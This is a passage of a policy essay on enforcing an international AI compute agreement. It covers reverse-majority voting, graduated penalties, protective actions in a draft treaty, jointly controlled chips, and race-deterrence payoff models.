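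The EU adopted a similar default rule for government deficits. In November 2003 the Commission wanted stronger measures against France and Germany, which were exceeding the limit of 3% of GDP, but too few governments voted in favour. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends against a euro country has taken effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments rejects it within ten days. In July 2016 the governments found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but the Commission itself recommended a fine of zero, and the governments agreed.

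Both systems made it harder to block a sanction by vote, but governments and officials found other ways to avoid one. Snapback had the same weakness when Russia and China blocked the panel meant to monitor the restored sanctions on Iran. An AI agency would need default rules for its staff and budget as well. Judges and inspectors could stay in office until members agreed on successors, and last year's budget could continue until members passed a new one. A sanction could remain in force during an appeal unless the appeal judges suspended it. The first penalty could follow automatically from a finding by the technical staff, without anyone having to propose it.

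A stronger objection is that a default rule also protects bad decisions. The American complaint about the Appellate Body deserves an answer, because judges who go beyond the text of a treaty impose obligations its members never accepted. Under reverse consensus, governments could not realistically overturn such a ruling, so the United States used the one veto it still had. This is a reason to prefer a reverse majority, which members could assemble to block a bad sanction.

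An accused state would still find it hard to exploit a reverse majority. Suppose 26 members vote on a sanction and each independently has a 40% chance of opposing it. A majority would oppose it, and so block it, only about 11% of the time. If the sanction needed unanimous support, it would pass only about twice in a million votes. Automatic sanctions should still be ones the agency can reverse, such as withholding new chips, because a majority may take time to correct a mistake.

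### Keeping accused states out of each other's cases

Hungary and Poland could shield each other because the EU treaty excludes an accused state only from the vote on its own case. The founders of an AI agency could write a broader exclusion into the agreement.

To prevent tactical accusations, the rule should exclude a state only from votes on sanctions, and only while the technical staff have an open finding against it. The exclusion should lapse after perhaps six months unless the staff renew the finding. An error could still deprive an innocent state of its vote at an important moment, but rival governments could not cause this by themselves.

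Excluding accused states from the vote matters less if it takes a majority to block a sanction, because two states shielding each other would rarely be enough. It matters more in a small body, where it can also fail. In the draft's two-member Executive Council, excluding the accused would leave its main rival as the only judge, which neither the United States nor China would accept. A seven-member council could exclude two members and still have five to decide the case.

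### Do violators need help or punishment?

The design so far assumes that states break rules because they gain from it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, disputed this in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials then tend to follow the rules out of habit and a sense of legal duty. In their view, most breaches happen because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks money or skilled staff, or the required changes take time. Sanctions do little about these causes and burden the states that impose them. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through regular reporting, discussion of disputed rules and technical help.

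George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually comply and that punishment is rare, but they thought this proved little because most treaties require only slightly more than states would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would. A deep treaty can bring larger shared gains, but a member also gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the threat of punishment has to be stronger.

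The experience of the EU's eastern members partly supports both views. Most of them followed ordinary EU law well without heavy penalties. Judicial independence required much more of the governments in Hungary and Poland, and even heavy penalties achieved only partial reform there. The argument from depth is hard to test more strictly because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

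The depth of an AI agreement would depend on where it set its limits. If it restricted only training runs a hundred times larger than any company planned, members would comply fully without changing anything. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit below the compute that some leading models had already used by 2025. Under that limit, governments would have to stop work that their own companies wanted to do, so by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning the agreement would need strong penalties.

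The same agreement would also produce the breaches that Chayes and Chayes describe. A regulator might be short of engineers, or two governments might honestly disagree about how to count compute when a company combines several models. Treating these as cheating would create needless conflict. But if members mistook a secret training run for a staffing problem, the violator would have time to finish it. Members might not know at first which kind of breach they faced. The test suggested earlier, offering money or experts, would help them find out, but the offer would need a short deadline.

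### Steps, deadlines and terms of return

Penalties should increase in steps, so that a late report does not lead to the same response as a hidden data centre. Each step needs a deadline, because the Article 7 hearings showed that governments can talk for a long time without reaching a decision. Each step also needs stated terms for lifting the penalty, so that the violator knows what it will gain by complying.

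The table shows one possible sequence. The five-day and 24-hour time limits come from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The 30-day order adapts a power in the draft that would let the head of its technical body tighten the compute limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency. The other time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Time limit | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency asks for an explanation | Reply within 5 days | Staff confirm the explanation |
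| Members offer money or experts | 30 days to accept | The neglected work resumes |
| Inspectors ask to enter a suspected site | Access within 24 hours | They complete their checks |
| The head of the technical staff orders a training run to stop | At once, for up to 30 days | Staff clear the run, or a longer ban replaces the order |
| The agency stops new chips and access to newer models | Automatic if the state misses the deadline for a remedy | Inspectors confirm that practice has changed |
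| Members suspend voting rights, then consider expulsion | Review every six months | Staff close the finding |

A determined violator could use every step to gain time. The agency should therefore be able to stop a suspected training run before settling the legal dispute, just as the EU court suspended Poland's Supreme Court law before ruling on it. Otherwise, the company might finish training a prohibited model during the dispute. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, the agency could compensate the company for the few weeks of computing time it lost.

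Terms of return are hard to set because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Aarne and Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a violator could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections. The agency could also require the violator to account for all its chips. These terms would not undo the violation, but inspectors could check whether the state had met them.

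### Protective actions in the draft treaty

Most proposals for AI agreements say more about detecting violations than about responding to them. Scher and Thiergart, for example, leave enforcement outside the scope of their report. The draft by Scher and colleagues is unusually explicit about responses. If its Executive Council finds a violation, the Council can require more monitoring, demand that the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from cyberattacks on AI projects to seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force.

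Any member could also take such action on its own, against a member or an outsider, if it had credible evidence of a project to build AI much smarter than humans in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to announce what it was targeting and what would lead it to end the action, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

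The promise to stop addresses one problem seen in Iran, where the government doubted that compliance would protect it from attack. But each member would still judge the quality of the evidence for itself, and the review would come after the damage. A strike on a data centre could also miss copies of the model stored elsewhere. The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to account for the uranium.

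### Chips that several states control

Other proposals would prevent violations by controlling the chips themselves. The system proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would require companies to have a licence to use the chips, and built-in limits would prevent them from training a model above the threshold. The paper compares this to an employer withholding income tax before paying wages, so that the tax office has less to recover later. Regulators could still fine violators or seize illegal chips. The paper acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

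Aarne and Petrie describe chips with an additional secure processor that would enforce rules signed by several states. No state could rewrite the rules alone, so none could leave the agreement immediately. A country with its own chip industry could start making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and the others would have warning. The draft treaty mentions related options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large chip clusters.

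Much depends on how many signatures a chip needs to keep running. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a licence from any one of several major states is enough. This protects a country from a hostile rival, but it also lets one friendly state keep a violator's chips running, so members can again shield each other. If every major state had to sign, any of them could shut down a country that had done nothing wrong. Requiring a majority avoids both extremes but is still weak when there are few members. If there were only three blocs, for example, two could make demands of the third.

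Locked chips could also make an agreement less stable. If a state secretly found a way around the locks and then refused to approve rule changes that would unlock its rivals' chips, it could train whatever it liked while they remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies compliance may be more stable, because the other states can respond as soon as they detect a violation.

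They illustrate this with a model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, x the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and v the chance that the first violator wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither bloc gains by violating the agreement if

W(1 − x)v < 1.

With W at 1.5 and x at 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as v is below 0.74. Fast detection should keep v near 0.5, since the other side can start racing almost at once, but a secret way around the locks could push v much higher. If winning is worth 2.5 instead of 1.5, violation is worthwhile even with v at 0.5, because 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 is more than 1. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe, and that including this could make violation somewhat more tempting.

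### Could fear of a race replace enforcement?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an agreement would need strong enforcement. They start from the assumption behind calls to race, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival might attack before the project was finished. The winner might also lose control of the system, or its own institutions might not survive such a concentration of power. Governments that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody raced, and the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

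The paper calls the situation a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, it can expect 10t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, from racing. Holding back is better if t is above one ninth, so even imperfect verification might create enough trust.

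The conclusion depends on these illustrative payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9, t would have to be at least one half. If it were worth more than 10, a state would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one. A government concerned mainly with its own survival would build the system despite the danger to humanity.

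Shared fear could help start an agreement, but it is a weak way to keep members complying. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. If both later became worried enough to sign one, an election or a change of leadership could bring in a government that saw less danger. Fear would also do little to prevent small violations. A company that exceeded a compute limit by 20% might gain a useful product, and its government might not regard this as starting a race.

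### A violation by the United States or China

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council acts by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected site. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself and, apparently, a finding against itself. Both can also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Expelling either would leave one of the two leading AI powers outside the agreement, and attacking either would risk nuclear war.

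Finke concludes that if states cannot shut down each other's AI, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The WTO's experience is discouraging, since the United States has kept the Appellate Body empty for years despite the objections of most members. Weaker states can still complain, as Brazil did on 24 November 2026 when it requested a panel on additional American duties (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). But if Brazil wins, the United States can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to the empty Appellate Body.

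Material pressure has sometimes worked. In 2003, after WTO judges ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, many of them from politically contested states. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. But when Antigua and Barbuda won a case about online gambling, WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, and the American restrictions stayed in place. Unlike Antigua and Barbuda, the EU had a market large enough to hurt American exporters, and it chose targets that mattered to the president.

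Chip supply could provide similar leverage, because no country makes advanced chips by itself. American companies rely on factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines. Together these suppliers could slow either great power's expansion, but they could not switch off the chips it already had. Taiwan depends on American military support, so it would be very reluctant to join sanctions against the United States. The threat would be less effective against China because the United States already restricts chip exports there. Since China faces part of the penalty whether or not it complies, the agreement would have to relax those restrictions in return for compliance.

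The most credible response to a violation by one great power is for the other to resume its own training, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, complying alone can put a state at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. This threat deters a government that fears a race but encourages one that expects to win. Carrying it out would also end the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure. A milder response would be to exceed the agreed limit by the same amount as the violator and promise to stop when the violator does.

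Two other tools don't require anyone to punish a great power. The technical staff could publish their findings without a vote, which would give courts, legislators and company employees inside the country evidence to act on. Polish judges used the EU court's order in a similar way when they returned to work in 2018. The draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve in writing every declared training run above its lower threshold. If either side withholds approval, the run cannot lawfully start, so a veto prevents training instead of protecting a violator. This rule cannot stop a secret run, but it would make it harder for either government to widen an exemption openly.

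Joint control of chips would be stronger still, if the hardware worked and the United States and China both accepted it. Neither is likely to accept new controls after joining, because it would then have little to gain from them. Smaller members could not insist on the controls beforehand, since an agreement that lacked either country would be worth little to them. Only the United States and China could credibly refuse to sign unless the other accepted the controls, so each would have to make that demand before the agreement took effect.
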